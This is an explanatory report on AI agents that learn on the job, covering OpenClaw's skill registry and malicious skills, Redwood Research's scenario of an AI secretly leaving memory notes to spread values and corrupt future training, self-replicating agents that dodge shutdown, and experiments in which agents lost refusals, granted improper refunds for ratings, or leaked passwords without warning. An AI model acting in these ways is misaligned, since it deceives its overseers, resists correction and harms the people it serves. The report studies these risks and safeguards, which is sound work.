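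The scans missed some malicious skills. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the registry from February to May and found five that were still available. Three delivered software that stole data. A fourth posed as a financial adviser and steered people toward products that earned its publisher a commission. The fifth had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency, which let the operator buy a new token cheaply and sell it at the expense of later buyers. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts responsible.

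In June the maintainers added a description of what each skill does and where it came from, along with a scan for hidden instructions by NVIDIA's software. They conceded in OpenClaw's announcement that the poor reputation of skill files "is earned". They also released scan results for 67,453 skill versions so that outside researchers could study the problem.

### The project in late 2026

Willison (2026) reported that Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and said he would hand the project to an independent foundation. The foundation had a full-time team by July. On 31 August it released OpenClaw 2.0, which changed almost every major part of the program, including memory, skills and permissions. 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026) reports that 933 people contributed and that the project had gone almost seven weeks without a release because it had outgrown its old development process.

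In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) announced a version of OpenClaw with stricter security boundaries and records of what agents do. He acknowledged that use of persistent agents "remains limited" and that most organisations' IT departments banned platforms like OpenClaw by default. Red Hat and OpenAI were testing the new version internally. At OpenAI, one agent with access to the company's code could find the cause of a fault, write a fix and add it to the product.

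The number of agents can grow quickly even while companies remain cautious, because one enthusiast can create dozens in an afternoon. A firm has to decide whether even one agent should see its accounts, so the agents that could do the most damage, or learn the most valuable work, may be among the slowest to join the fleet.

### How far a lesson travels

Suppose an accountant's agent works out how to complete a new tax form, and she publishes the method as a skill. Once the scan clears it, an agent owner in another country could be using it within minutes. Cursor takes about five hours to turn feedback into new weights, but a lesson shared as text requires no training and no release by a model developer.

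The skill could also cross between models from different companies, which a weight update cannot do. Differences in agent software are not much of a barrier either, because Nous Research, which makes the rival Hermes agent, provides a tool that imports an OpenClaw agent's personality, memories and skills. This broadens step 2 of the argument, because an improvement to a shared skill could reach agents across a fleet that uses different models and software.

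But the improvement reaches only the agents whose owners install it. That slows the spread of useful lessons and gives people a chance to reject harmful ones. A skill's behavior can change after installation, however. The publisher of the financial-adviser skill could change which products it recommended without any action by the people who had installed it, and so alter the advice of every agent with the skill at once. Owners who had read the original instructions carefully would still not have known what their agents would later recommend.

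A skill's instructions are readable text, but that protects an owner only if someone competent reads them, and many owners probably don't. According to VPN Central, some of the malicious skills from early February were downloaded thousands of times. Some of those downloads may not have harmed anyone, and automatic scanning has improved since then.

Copying a skill also doesn't ensure that an agent can use it. Detailed advice on a complicated merger might not help an OpenClaw agent that runs on a small model much, just as a stronger model's notes did little for the weaker one in *Continual-ARC*. A skill that includes a working program can still help such an agent, because the agent can run a program it could never have written, such as a reliable tax calculator. Step 3 is therefore more plausible for abilities that people can package as tools than for judgment.

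ClawHub also collects lessons without combining them. A bookkeeper's agent could install any of tens of thousands of skills, but it would still have to find the right one and resolve any conflicts between skills. Cursor's training reconciles such conflicts in one set of weights, though imperfectly. With OpenClaw, the owner or the agent has to reconcile them for each task.

Studies of Moltbook, where nobody organises agents to teach one another, are better evidence that behaviour can spread through text than that skill can. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents there for a month and found that they responded strongly to approval and adopted each community's norms, but engaged in little real dialogue. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that much of the activity may have been a shallow imitation of human conversation. An agent can copy the style of popular posts without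 saving anything that helps with its owner's work.

### Whether values could spread too

Some Moltbook agents took up "Crustafarianism", a mock religion about memory and identity. *Let There Be Claws* describes it as a viral template, but it's unclear from public posts how much of it came from the agents and how much from people prompting them. Owners had an average of 88 accounts each, so a few people could have produced a lot of apparent agreement.

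People have also helped personas spread between copies of a chatbot. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", mystical characters that appeared in chatbot conversations. The personas persuaded users to bring them back in new chats and to post prompts that would help other people do the same. This is the clearest observed case of a persona spreading through text, and it depended on human help at each step.

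Shared memory could remove the need for that help. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that a copy that comes to seek lasting influence has a motive to win over later copies through its notes, and that any copy it persuades has the same motive. Such aims can therefore spread even if they are rare at first, and Mallen thinks many of them are dangerous. In his example, an AI objects to how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems and secretly leaves notes about the issue in a memory that people can't read. Later copies care more and more about the issue, until they are willing to corrupt the training of future models.

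Whether such an aim spreads depends on how many new notes each note produces. Suppose 1,000 agents read each note, and one reader in 2,000 adopts the aim and writes another note. Each note then produces half a new note on average, and the aim soon stops spreading. If one reader in 500 does so, each note produces two more, and a single note leads to about a thousand new ones in the tenth round. OpenClaw's private memories keep the number of readers low. A popular skill, or a memory bank that every agent searches, would raise it.

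Tests before release might miss the problem, because the aim could be absent or extremely rare at that point. Mallen argued that testers could build an artificial memory as large as the real one but couldn't easily reproduce the long chain of notes that would develop over months of use. He also called the risk "currently speculative" and knew of no clear example. One reason for doubt is that training probably shapes a model's aims more strongly than accumulated notes do, so notes may be unlikely to create a desire for influence if training hasn't. That is less reassuring if a developer works hard to remove such aims during training and then ignores what the agents write afterwards.

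Mallen's remedies include keeping memory in plain text, dividing it into separate banks, deleting it periodically, and using a monitor that can't read it and so can't be persuaded by it. OpenClaw does the first two by default, though Mallen warns that even readable text might carry a hidden message. Resetting the agents to their original state would be the hardest remedy to apply, because each OpenClaw owner would have to restore the files separately, whereas a single developer could reset all the copies it runs.

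### Agents that copy themselves

*Personality Self-Replicators* considers what could happen if an agent had no owner to do this. The files that make an OpenClaw agent distinctive take up about 50 kilobytes. Even with the agent's history, they are unlikely to exceed a millionth of the size of a large model's weights, so an agent could copy itself to another computer in about a second. The copy would then call a commercial model over the internet or use one that anybody can download.

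Copying an agent in this way is easy, and owners already do it when they move to a new machine. Egg Syntax conjectures that an agent could copy itself without a responsible owner, pay for its own computing and keep spreading. This was a forecast when the essay was published in March 2026. Egg Syntax expects selection to make the problem worse, because copies with small changes that helped them survive would become more common. Such copies could come to behave as if they sought influence even if none of them had planned to, which would bypass the first step in Mallen's argument.

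A copied agent would need somewhere to run, access to a capable model and a source of money, so hosting companies, model developers and payment services could each cut it off. But it could switch to another model, and a host might not notice one more small program on its servers. Egg Syntax expects harm like that from computer viruses, such as scams, spam and stolen computing power, not a threat to civilisation. Viruses can be persistent, though. Police from eight countries acted together against the Emotet malware in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year.

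The copies might also behave differently from the original, even with the same files. In *MoltNet*, agents' behaviour only weakly matched their declared personalities, and a different model could interpret the same SOUL.md differently. An agent that moved between models to avoid a shutdown might therefore lose some of the character that had led it to copy itself.

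## Company data barriers and rollout controls

An OpenClaw owner can publish a skill for strangers to install, but a firm that buys a bookkeeping agent from a large provider has a contract whose data terms limit what the provider can learn from the firm's accounts. Those terms restrict the pooling in step 3. Version controls let the firm decide when to start using a changed model or agent, which could slow the spread in step 2.

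### What OpenAI may learn from a firm's work

OpenAI doesn't train its models on what business customers send or the answers they receive unless the customer opts in, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. This policy covers both the business versions of ChatGPT and the API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models.

In its services agreement, OpenAI also agrees not to use a customer's content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. That wording covers more than training. If an accountant corrects the entry for an insurance premium, OpenAI can't train on the exchange, and it apparently can't extract the rule and add it to other customers' instructions either. The version for US government customers includes an explicit exception that lets OpenAI train on a customer's content for that customer's sole benefit.

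A firm can therefore have a model that learns from the firm's own work. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's commitment that such models are "never served to or shared with other customers or used to train other models". For the ChatGPT agents that firms use in the messaging program Slack, OpenAI labels each organisation's data with an identifier and by default does not combine it with other organisations' data, according to Slack's *ChatGPT Agents*. OpenAI's privacy team also investigates cases where business data may have ended up in the wrong systems, so the separation depends partly on catching mistakes.

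Even with permission, a provider can learn only from records that still exist. Administrators of those Slack agents choose how long to keep data, with a minimum of 90 days, and OpenAI normally removes deleted conversations within 30 days. Some API customers can have OpenAI keep nothing after it answers a request. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes a system, in preview since August, that is meant to make this possible for the most advanced models while OpenAI still monitors for dangerous use. Keeping nothing leaves OpenAI with no records from that customer to pool later, and with less evidence if somebody plants a false instruction and the agent pays the wrong supplier.

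Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may also be able to read, share and remove employees' content and see logs of their usage, according to OpenAI's *Service terms*. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers switch memory off for the whole organisation. This stops an employee's saved notes from influencing the agent, but does not affect changes to the model's weights.

### Personal accounts

For individual ChatGPT users, the default is the opposite, and OpenAI may train on their conversations unless they opt out or use a temporary chat, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also allow training unless the user opts out. A bookkeeper who pastes a client's invoices into a personal account therefore puts them under consumer terms, whatever contract the firm has signed.

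Users can also give away a method deliberately. ChatGPT lets people build customised versions, called GPTs, from their own instructions and files. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, anyone who shares a GPT grants the company an irrevocable licence to use, copy, modify and distribute its contents. The clause doesn't mention training. Still, an accountant who shares a GPT for closing the year's books gives OpenAI a written procedure, the form that other agents could most easily use.

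Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so consumer conversations could teach a model a good deal of ordinary bookkeeping. They would teach it less about long jobs that require access to a firm's ledger, bank and email, or about how those jobs turned out months later. Reed thinks a laboratory lacks this knowledge, which is mostly in data covered by business contracts.

### Who decides when the model changes

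After OpenAI tightened its data policy in March 2023, Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* reported that OpenAI's API models have version numbers and don't change in response to customers' requests. A firm that has tested one version can keep using it while it tests the next.

Microsoft applies the same idea to the whole agent in Foundry, its platform for building and running agents. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* advises engineers to lock the version customers are using before they create a new one, test the exact version they intend to release, and then approve the switch. Otherwise, some users could receive a different version of the agent from the one that passed the tests.

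Convenience can lead firms to give up control over which models they use. In November 2026 Microsoft turned on automatic model selection by default in supported Foundry projects, according to Microsoft's *From model choice to your durable advantage*. Software called a model router sends easy requests to small, fast models and hard ones to stronger models, choosing among 44 from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If Microsoft added a model that learned much better, that model could start handling a firm's requests without anyone at the firm choosing it. A firm that wants to know which model does its accounts has to give up some of the convenience of automatic selection.

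### Foundry's improvement loop

The same month, Microsoft announced Foundry features that turn an agent's mistakes into proposed improvements. This resembles on-the-job learning, except that a person reviews the improvements before they reach the agent.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Foundry saves each run's request, tool calls and answer, and scores live work | Software | Generally available |
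| Diagnose | Software finds recurring faults; experts rate and comment on records | The agent's owner checks the diagnosis | Fault-finding available; expert notes in preview |
| Propose | The optimizer rewrites instructions, skills or tool descriptions, or tries another model | A developer or an approved schedule starts the run | Preview |
| Rank | The optimizer compares each candidate's scores with the current agent's | A developer picks a candidate | Preview |
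| Check | An engineer reviews the change, and software runs tests kept out of the search | The engineer, then the tests | The customer builds this stage |
| Release | The new version starts work and becomes the baseline | The customer | The customer controls this stage |

Suppose a shop's agent sometimes changes an order before checking whether the customer is entitled to a change. Every tool works, so no error appears, but the mistake recurs in the records. Microsoft Foundry's optimizer might propose an instruction to check first. Brady (2026) states in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* that the optimizer "never changes a production agent automatically".

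Microsoft describes how a customer can run the whole cycle on a schedule or in response to an alert. Engineers first rule out causes that new instructions can't fix, such as a tool that has stopped responding or a change in how the software calculates scores. Foundry then samples the records and, by default, removes private content. It can also discard near-repeats using MinHash, a quick way to estimate how much two texts overlap. This partly answers the earlier question of whether a system can pick out the useful hours of a fleet's work without studying all of them, but MinHash doesn't measure how well the agent did each job.

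The tests are weaker than they sound. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* explains that software turns old conversations into scenarios for a simulated customer, and the agent generates new responses. The optimizer first runs the unchanged agent, so that a candidate version doesn't get credit for fixing a fault that wouldn't have recurred anyway. If there are enough records, one group of conversations guides the changes and another tests them. Otherwise, the same conversations can do both, and the candidate may have learned to handle only those cases, though Foundry reports this limitation.

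Testing a candidate can also do harm before anyone approves it. The agent uses its real tools during a test, so it could alter a live database. A bookkeeping agent with permission to send money could pay a bill while testing a candidate that the accountant later rejects. Microsoft recommends read-only access or separate test systems.

Microsoft has released the optimizer in stages. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced it for selected customers and planned wider access 30 days later. In August, Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* still advised against using it for production work, and in November InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reported that the optimizer and the training options remained in preview. Patel expected this sort of visible, unfinished version, though most of what the optimizer improves is text.

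*Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues) describes an extension that writes reusable skills from the records. Other new features let customers change a model's weights. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reports that organisations can use their own data to train supported models with reinforcement learning, on computing power supplied by Foundry.

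Human approval will become harder to sustain as companies run more agents. Microsoft justifies the optimizer by arguing that a team with ten agents can't keep tuning them by hand. If a large company had 1,000 agents, each with one proposed change a week, and an engineer spent fifteen minutes on each change, the reviews would take 250 hours a week, or full-time work for about six people. The company could save this time by releasing any candidate that passed the tests, without human review. Microsoft's optimizer wouldn't remove the review step on its own, but the customer writes the release rules and could presumably remove it.

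### Why private weights are expensive

A firm that wanted an agent to learn in its weights without sharing the lessons could have its own copy of the model. The difficulty is the cost of running it. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, and a single reading can serve every conversation then using those weights. Engineers call that group of conversations a batch. If B is the size of the batch and B* is the size at which the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, then roughly

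cost per token ∝ max(B*/B, 1).

Larger batches lower the cost per token until B reaches B*, after which the cost depends on the arithmetic. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel puts the efficient batch size for a large model like DeepSeek V3 at more than 2,400. A bank with 2,400 agents generating text at the same moment could therefore keep its own weights at little extra cost per token. With 240 agents, it would pay about ten times as much per token.

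The formula's penalty of 2,400 for one user is too high because DeepSeek V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Serving a single conversation therefore requires reading only about an eighteenth of the weights per token, which lowers the penalty to about 130, consistent with Patel's estimate of 100 or more. A ten-person bookkeeping firm couldn't justify a penalty that large for a model that had learned about its suppliers.

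Engineers can avoid most of this cost with adapters, the small add-ons to a frozen model. Suppose one layer of the model is a table W with 7,000 rows and 2,000 columns, which makes 14 million weights. A common kind of adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA,

where B is now a table of 7,000 by 16 and A is one of 16 by 2,000. Together they hold 144,000 numbers, about a hundredth of the original. All the firms can share the reading of W, and each needs only its own B and A in addition.

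When chips process 2,400 conversations from 2,400 different firms together, they read the 671 billion shared weights once. If every adapter is a hundredth the size of the weights it adjusts, each conversation needs another 0.37 billion, or about 890 billion in all. The number of weights read, and therefore the cost, a little more than doubles, whereas separate models would raise it 130-fold. The real figure would depend on the hardware and on how many conversations came from the same firm, but the cost would no longer rule out small customers.

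An adapter may not have enough room for a year of lessons. Patel makes his cost argument only for the case where a company's knowledge requires changes to all the weights. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, counts adapters among today's incomplete solutions because engineers usually train them once instead of building on them continually. An adapter also corrects one particular set of weights, so the firm will probably have to retrain it when the provider replaces the shared model. That gives the firm a reason to delay the upgrade.

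Johnston and Incera reported in January 2026 that firms mostly adapt models through the context rather than training them, often because training the largest commercial models is costly and complicated and providers offer limited support for it. They thought an Amazon service called Nova Forge might change this for specialised industries. It lets a company mix its own data with Amazon's at several points in a model's training and keep the resulting version private.

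Separate models also multiply the work of testing. Chan imagines that each of the 500 largest American companies has a model that learns about its business and updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. Current safety tests are too expensive to repeat anywhere near that often, and Chan thinks this could hold back deployment. A model that keeps learning may also adapt to the tests if they are run frequently.

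Both costs fall mainly on private learning. A provider that updates one set of weights for everybody has full batches and only one new version to test. The expense of private weights therefore gives little protection against a sudden jump. It could even encourage pooling, since sharing a model would be the cheapest way for small firms to get one that learns.

### What could persuade firms to share

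Patel and Forethought both expect many firms to let a provider learn from them in return for payment. Patel thinks providers would especially subsidize customers with difficult, valuable work, and that firms which refused might lose access to the best models.

A provider could collect a lot of experience even if most of its customers refused to share their data. On the earlier assumptions, a million agents produce 20,000 useful hours of new experience a day. If the owners of 1% of them agreed to share, and the same fraction of their work was useful, the provider would get 200 hours a day, or a full working year every ten days. The useful fraction would probably be higher, because a smaller group of agents would duplicate less of each other's work. But banks and hospitals have more to lose from sharing than design studios do, so the model might learn least about the work in which mistakes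 are most serious.

A provider might also ask firms to share what an agent has learned without sharing their records. A bookkeeping agent could pass on the rule about annual premiums without any client's name or invoice. Or the provider could train an adapter on each firm's own systems, collect only the adapters and combine them. OpenAI's current terms appear to rule out both methods unless the customer agrees, but a firm that would never share its ledger might agree to share a rule about insurance.

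However, removing the private details can remove part of the lesson. A rule to query large invoices from new suppliers is safe to share but fairly obvious. A more useful rule may include the supplier, the kind of invoice and what the fraud looked like, and a competitor could recognise the firm from those details. Changes to weights are harder to read than a rule, so the firm would also find it harder to check what it is giving away. Pooling by this route would work better for general methods than for the detailed knowledge that makes an experienced employee valuable.

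Competition could weaken the defaults, although it has recently strengthened them for business customers. Until March 2023, OpenAI could use API data in training, and it has since promised not to do so without permission. Its 2026 work on storing no data from the use of its strongest models is also an attempt to win cautious customers. Microsoft sells access to many companies' models, so it has a commercial interest in keeping each firm's lessons with that firm. It tells firms that their expertise should not "deepen their dependence on any one AI lab".

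Customers lose little from these promises while models learn little from use. If pooling worked well, a bookkeeping firm that refused to share its data would have an agent learning from one office, while its competitor's agent learned from thousands. The firm's managers might then choose to opt in. Patel's forecast is plausible for that situation, but it can't be tested against the record so far, because no provider has yet had a shared learner good enough to put firms that refuse at a serious disadvantage.

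### When the provider changes the shared model

The barriers differ in what they obstruct, as the table shows for a firm that keeps its provider's default data terms.

| Barrier | Effect on an upgrade reaching the firm's agents | Effect on pooling between firms |
|---|---|---|
| No training on business data | None | Blocks it until customers agree |
| Separate storage and private custom models | None | Blocks it |
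| No retention | None | Leaves the provider no records |
| Memory switched off | Stops an improvement that relies on saved notes | Removes one source of lessons |
| Fixed model version | Delays it until the firm switches or the provider withdraws the version | None |
| Review and regression tests | Delay it, and may stop a faulty version | None |
| Cost of separate weights | None if everyone shares the new model | Favours it |

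The rules on business data do not affect upgrades that the provider develops from other data. The provider could discover a better learning method in its own laboratory, use it to train a model on consumer conversations and the work of paid experts and employees, and release the result as an ordinary new model. The flattering GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users within two days and did not require access to any company's accounts. A business agent that always used the newest model would receive such an upgrade just as quickly.

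A fixed model version would delay the upgrade only for firms that had chosen one, and many of those would want to switch if the new model was much better. Regression tests would delay it further, but they check whether the agent still does its present job, so a model that books premiums correctly and has also become a capable hacker would pass. At that point, the firm's limits on the agent's permissions would matter more than anything in its data contract.

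The effects of the new ability would depend on where the lessons were stored. Under OpenAI's current terms, a business agent could learn quickly from its own firm, but its lessons would stay there. Every firm might get an agent in the same week that was much better at learning, and the agents would then diverge as each learned from a different firm. A bookkeeping provider with ten thousand clients could still pool a great deal of experience inside its own organisation if its client contracts allowed it. Patel's single AI that learns every job would need either enough firms that agreed to share or enough experience from outside business contracts.

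## Experiments on whether harmful change in a learning agent can be seen

Agents that learn from different firms will diverge, and their provider will need to know whether any has become less safe. Step 5 of the argument is that learning could shift an agent's goals or outpace its safeguards. People who expect a gradual transition reply that such changes would be visible in time. By late 2026, researchers had begun to test both claims, mostly with small models or simulated office work.

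### Why work could change an agent

Before release, a developer chooses what to reward, and can remove exercises that teach a model to cheat and add others that reinforce honesty. Learning on the job would amount to another stage of training, which would reward the model for doing well at whatever work a customer assigned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with human careers. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and negotiators often get better at manipulation. A bookkeeping agent whose owner praised every low tax bill might similarly learn to understate income.

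An agent might also revise its goals by thinking about them. Suppose a client wants an optimistic forecast to show the bank. The agent is supposed to be both helpful and honest, so it has to decide which comes first, and it may save its answer as a general rule. The essay draws on Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person with ordinary moral views who becomes a utilitarian goes through a similar change, which may lead to more concern for animals or, at the extreme, a justification for atrocities. Some developers encourage reflection, including Anthropic, which hopes Claude will endorse its values after examining them, according to the constitution that describes the character the company wants Claude to have. A learning agent could carry the conclusions it reaches this way into later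 work.

As Knoche warned, an unchanged goal can have new effects if an agent begins to categorise things differently. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gives the example of an agent that is meant to be helpful and honest toward people and concludes that some AIs are people. He compares this to a child who learns where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian. Herd thinks most lessons only help an agent pursue the goals it already has. It is difficult to block the few that redirect the agent without also blocking useful ones.

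Other researchers doubt that agents will question their goals, since an agent can think about how to do a job without asking whether the job is worth doing. Better training of a model's character might also make its values hard to change. Herd pointed out in April 2025 that researchers could study this with existing agents. Later experiments mostly measured simpler changes, such as whether an agent still refused harmful requests.

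### Agents that learned from harmless work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested the safety of agents before and after they improved themselves in several ways. In one experiment, models invented programming problems and trained their own weights on the attempts. Every model became less safe, although the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training on two models with seven billion weights and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

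An agent's own notes also made it much less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though its weights did not change. A coding agent built on a model with 480 billion weights spent three rounds repairing real software and writing down strategies. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests on which it produced working harmful code, by the test's measure, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

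A simulated customer-service agent changed more suddenly. Shao and colleagues tested it with ten questions after every ten rounds of work. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned that refunds earn high ratings. One run with ten questions per test can't show how common such collapses are, but it does show that a long clean record is weak evidence of safety in the near future, and that good logs can reveal the cause of a collapse afterwards.

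The researchers also wrote 40 histories in which a bad shortcut had worked well. In one, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took an unsafe action in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the history. Because the researchers composed the histories, the experiment measures how readily a model follows a misleading record, not how often ordinary work produces one.

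Bad behaviour may also increase over time for reasons unrelated to learning. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one Enron employee's mailbox, sent as the energy company approached collapse. Unsafe replies accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers asked the agent the same 40 questions with the memory from its first 200 tasks, then its first 400, and so on, without letting it save anything. They also asked each question with the memory removed. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the agent answered safely without memory and the unsafe content matched something it had retrieved.

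They did this in a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar's office, each with about 4,000 interactions and no attacker. A typical violation would be an assistant answering one diabetic patient with details of another's treatment. The rate of violations due to memory climbed to 30–50% in memory systems that searched widely through old material, but usually stayed at 10–20% in a system that favoured recent material. These rates are far above what a real office would see, because the researchers picked questions that had caused trouble in a trial run. Randomly chosen questions gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

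Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted passwords on computers that ran OpenClaw and a similar program, SecLaw, and gave agents 20 ordinary programming jobs. They also gave the agents up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated notes. In all seven combinations of model and program, agents exposed more passwords as the notes grew. GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in up to 10% of jobs on OpenClaw, which is only two jobs, and up to 30% on SecLaw. No agent warned that it had done something unsafe.

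Even an accurate note about a customer can do damage when an agent applies it to a task it shouldn't affect. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 105 situations in which a remembered trait, such as impatience or care with money, should not have affected the task. For example, a bookkeeping agent with a stored note that its owner hates spending might choose the cheapest backup for tax records that the law requires the firm to keep. Models chose worse tool settings at rates of 38% to 83% with such memories, and 5% to 12% with neutral ones. The researchers had refined the situations to provoke this fault, so these too are stress-test figures.

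### Keeping refusals through later training

Safety training and new skills share the same weights, and Alssum and colleagues measured how much of the safety can be lost in one round of harmless training. They trained a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights to refuse harmful requests. After they then trained it on 5,000 mathematics problems, it complied with 66.0% of harmful requests. The result depended heavily on the content of the training, as the figure was only 6.2% when they instead used the mood of film reviews.

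The most reliable remedy was to keep rehearsing. Before the mathematics lessons, the researchers stored 250 safety examples together with z, the raw scores that the safe model had given to its possible next words. They then trained the model to minimise

error on the new task + λ × average of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²,

where f_θ(x) is the scores the changing model gives for a stored example x, and λ sets how strongly training holds those scores in place. Compliance with harmful requests was 0.5%, and accuracy in mathematics was 22% instead of 24.8%.

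Another method discouraged changes to the weights that had mattered most for safety. It left compliance at 44.8%, so limiting changes to weights doesn't necessarily limit changes in behaviour. A useful bound on drift would have to be based on measured behaviour.

Rehearsal can also make a model too cautious. When a tenth of the new training data was harmful, the model trained with rehearsal refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training. A bookkeeping agent with this fault might refuse to explain how auditors detect tax fraud.

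Shao and colleagues had less success with repairing a model afterwards. Their extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but together the results favour including safety training in every update. Alssum and colleagues tested only one round of new training, whereas an agent retrained nightly would have to keep refusing harmful requests through hundreds of rounds.

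### Measuring drift with known doses

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a small fall in its safety score may be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, 2026) addresses this by checking its test the way technicians check a laboratory scale, with repeated measurements and known weights. The main test uses 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would take more money, access or autonomy than its task needs. Another 30 are about whether it would accept being stopped or changed, and 35 are plainly harmful requests.

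To check for false alarms, Kaplan had each version of a model answer every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so a test with 95% confidence should wrongly report a difference about one time in twenty. On the self-interest questions, it did so for 2 of 40 versions. The smallest change he could reliably detect was 2.8 times the standard error. This was about three percentage points for a model that reasons before it answers and between 6.5 and 11 points for noisier models.

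Halving that threshold takes four times as many questions. A tester would need about 27,000 questions instead of 30 to catch a loss of a tenth of a point between one release and the next, the kind of slow drift that Cursor's tests might miss.

To control the amount of harm, Kaplan trained models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. Drift is the percentage-point change in how often the model gave the acceptable answer to the self-interest questions, relative to the same model trained only on correct advice.

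| Harmful share of training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal sign of power-seeking, as a share of its full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

At 75%, a tester who left reasoning on would have passed a model that had changed a great deal. The model was apparently not scheming, because its written reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers. Reasoning seems to have overridden the training, and as few as 256 tokens removed most of the drift. An operator loses that protection by turning reasoning off to save money, or by shortening it by mistake, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 in January 2026.

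Readings from inside the model gave an earlier but less specific signal. Training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking measure without making the model's behaviour worse, and this shift was about twice the size of the further shift caused by harmful content. An alarm based on this reading alone would go off after almost any useful training. A single overall score, by contrast, can miss a change in one trait. In a preliminary run across seven traits, the combined score didn't move detectably even though the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

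Kaplan tested two small models and caused the drift deliberately, so his doses show how sensitive the test is but not how fast deployed agents change. AI judges also easily recognised his questions as tests, which would matter if a model deliberately hid its drift.

### Estimates that come from simulations

More alarming figures for the speed of drift come from models of agents rather than observations of real ones. Chu reports that simulations suggest substantial divergence after about 1,000 interactions, but cautions that this is an order-of-magnitude estimate that depends on how varied the agent's work is. Chu credits the estimate to Lam and colleagues. The source appears to be *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper whose main text contains no such simulation.

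Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, puts the onset even earlier, after a median of 73 interactions. The task success rate eventually fell from 87.3% to 50.6%. All 847 workflows were simulated, so these figures depend on Rath's assumptions about how agents behave. The results suggest what to measure, but a firm couldn't use them to decide how often to retest its bookkeeping agent.

### Why a test before release covers less

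A developer can test a model in thousands of invented situations before release, but a bookkeeping agent that has worked for six months also acts on notes from that time, which no tester saw. Testing with an artificial memory of the same size would only partly help because, as Alex Mallen pointed out for Redwood Research, testers couldn't easily reproduce the chain of events that produces a real one.

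Developers can leave dangerous material, such as details of the systems that monitor a model, out of its training data. Learning on the job also weakens this safeguard, because an agent could pick up the material at work, and could remember and combine far more of it than fits in one session.

The alternative is to test again during use. Asking 40 questions after every 200 tasks, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, would add 20% to an agent's workload, not counting the grading. Testing every 2,000 tasks would cut this to 2%, but the customer-service agent went from stable to unsafe within ten rounds. Kaplan's questions are more thorough, but asking each one twice, with reasoning on and off, requires 1,580 answers. A provider with 10,000 client firms, each with its own memory, would need 15.8 million answers to test every memory once.

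If all those firms shared one set of updated weights and kept no memories, 1,580 answers would cover them all. With separate memories, the provider could test only a sample. If one memory in a hundred had gone wrong, a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one bad memory, and the provider would still have to find the others.

The essay on safety and alignment suggests that companies may test agents without realistic memories and hope the results carry over. It expresses cautious optimism that this would be enough for text-based learning with tight limits. The experiments with growing memories give reason for less optimism, since every agent in them learned through text.

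### What an overseer can read

A lesson stored as text is much easier to isolate than one stored in the weights, because an overseer can remove the text. Al-Tawaha and colleagues could attribute a bad answer to the memory by asking the same model the same question without it. *DriftGuard* (2026) goes further and estimates, while the agent is working, how much each retrieved memory contributes to a possible drift. Its tests used deliberate attacks, so they are weaker evidence about harm from ordinary work.

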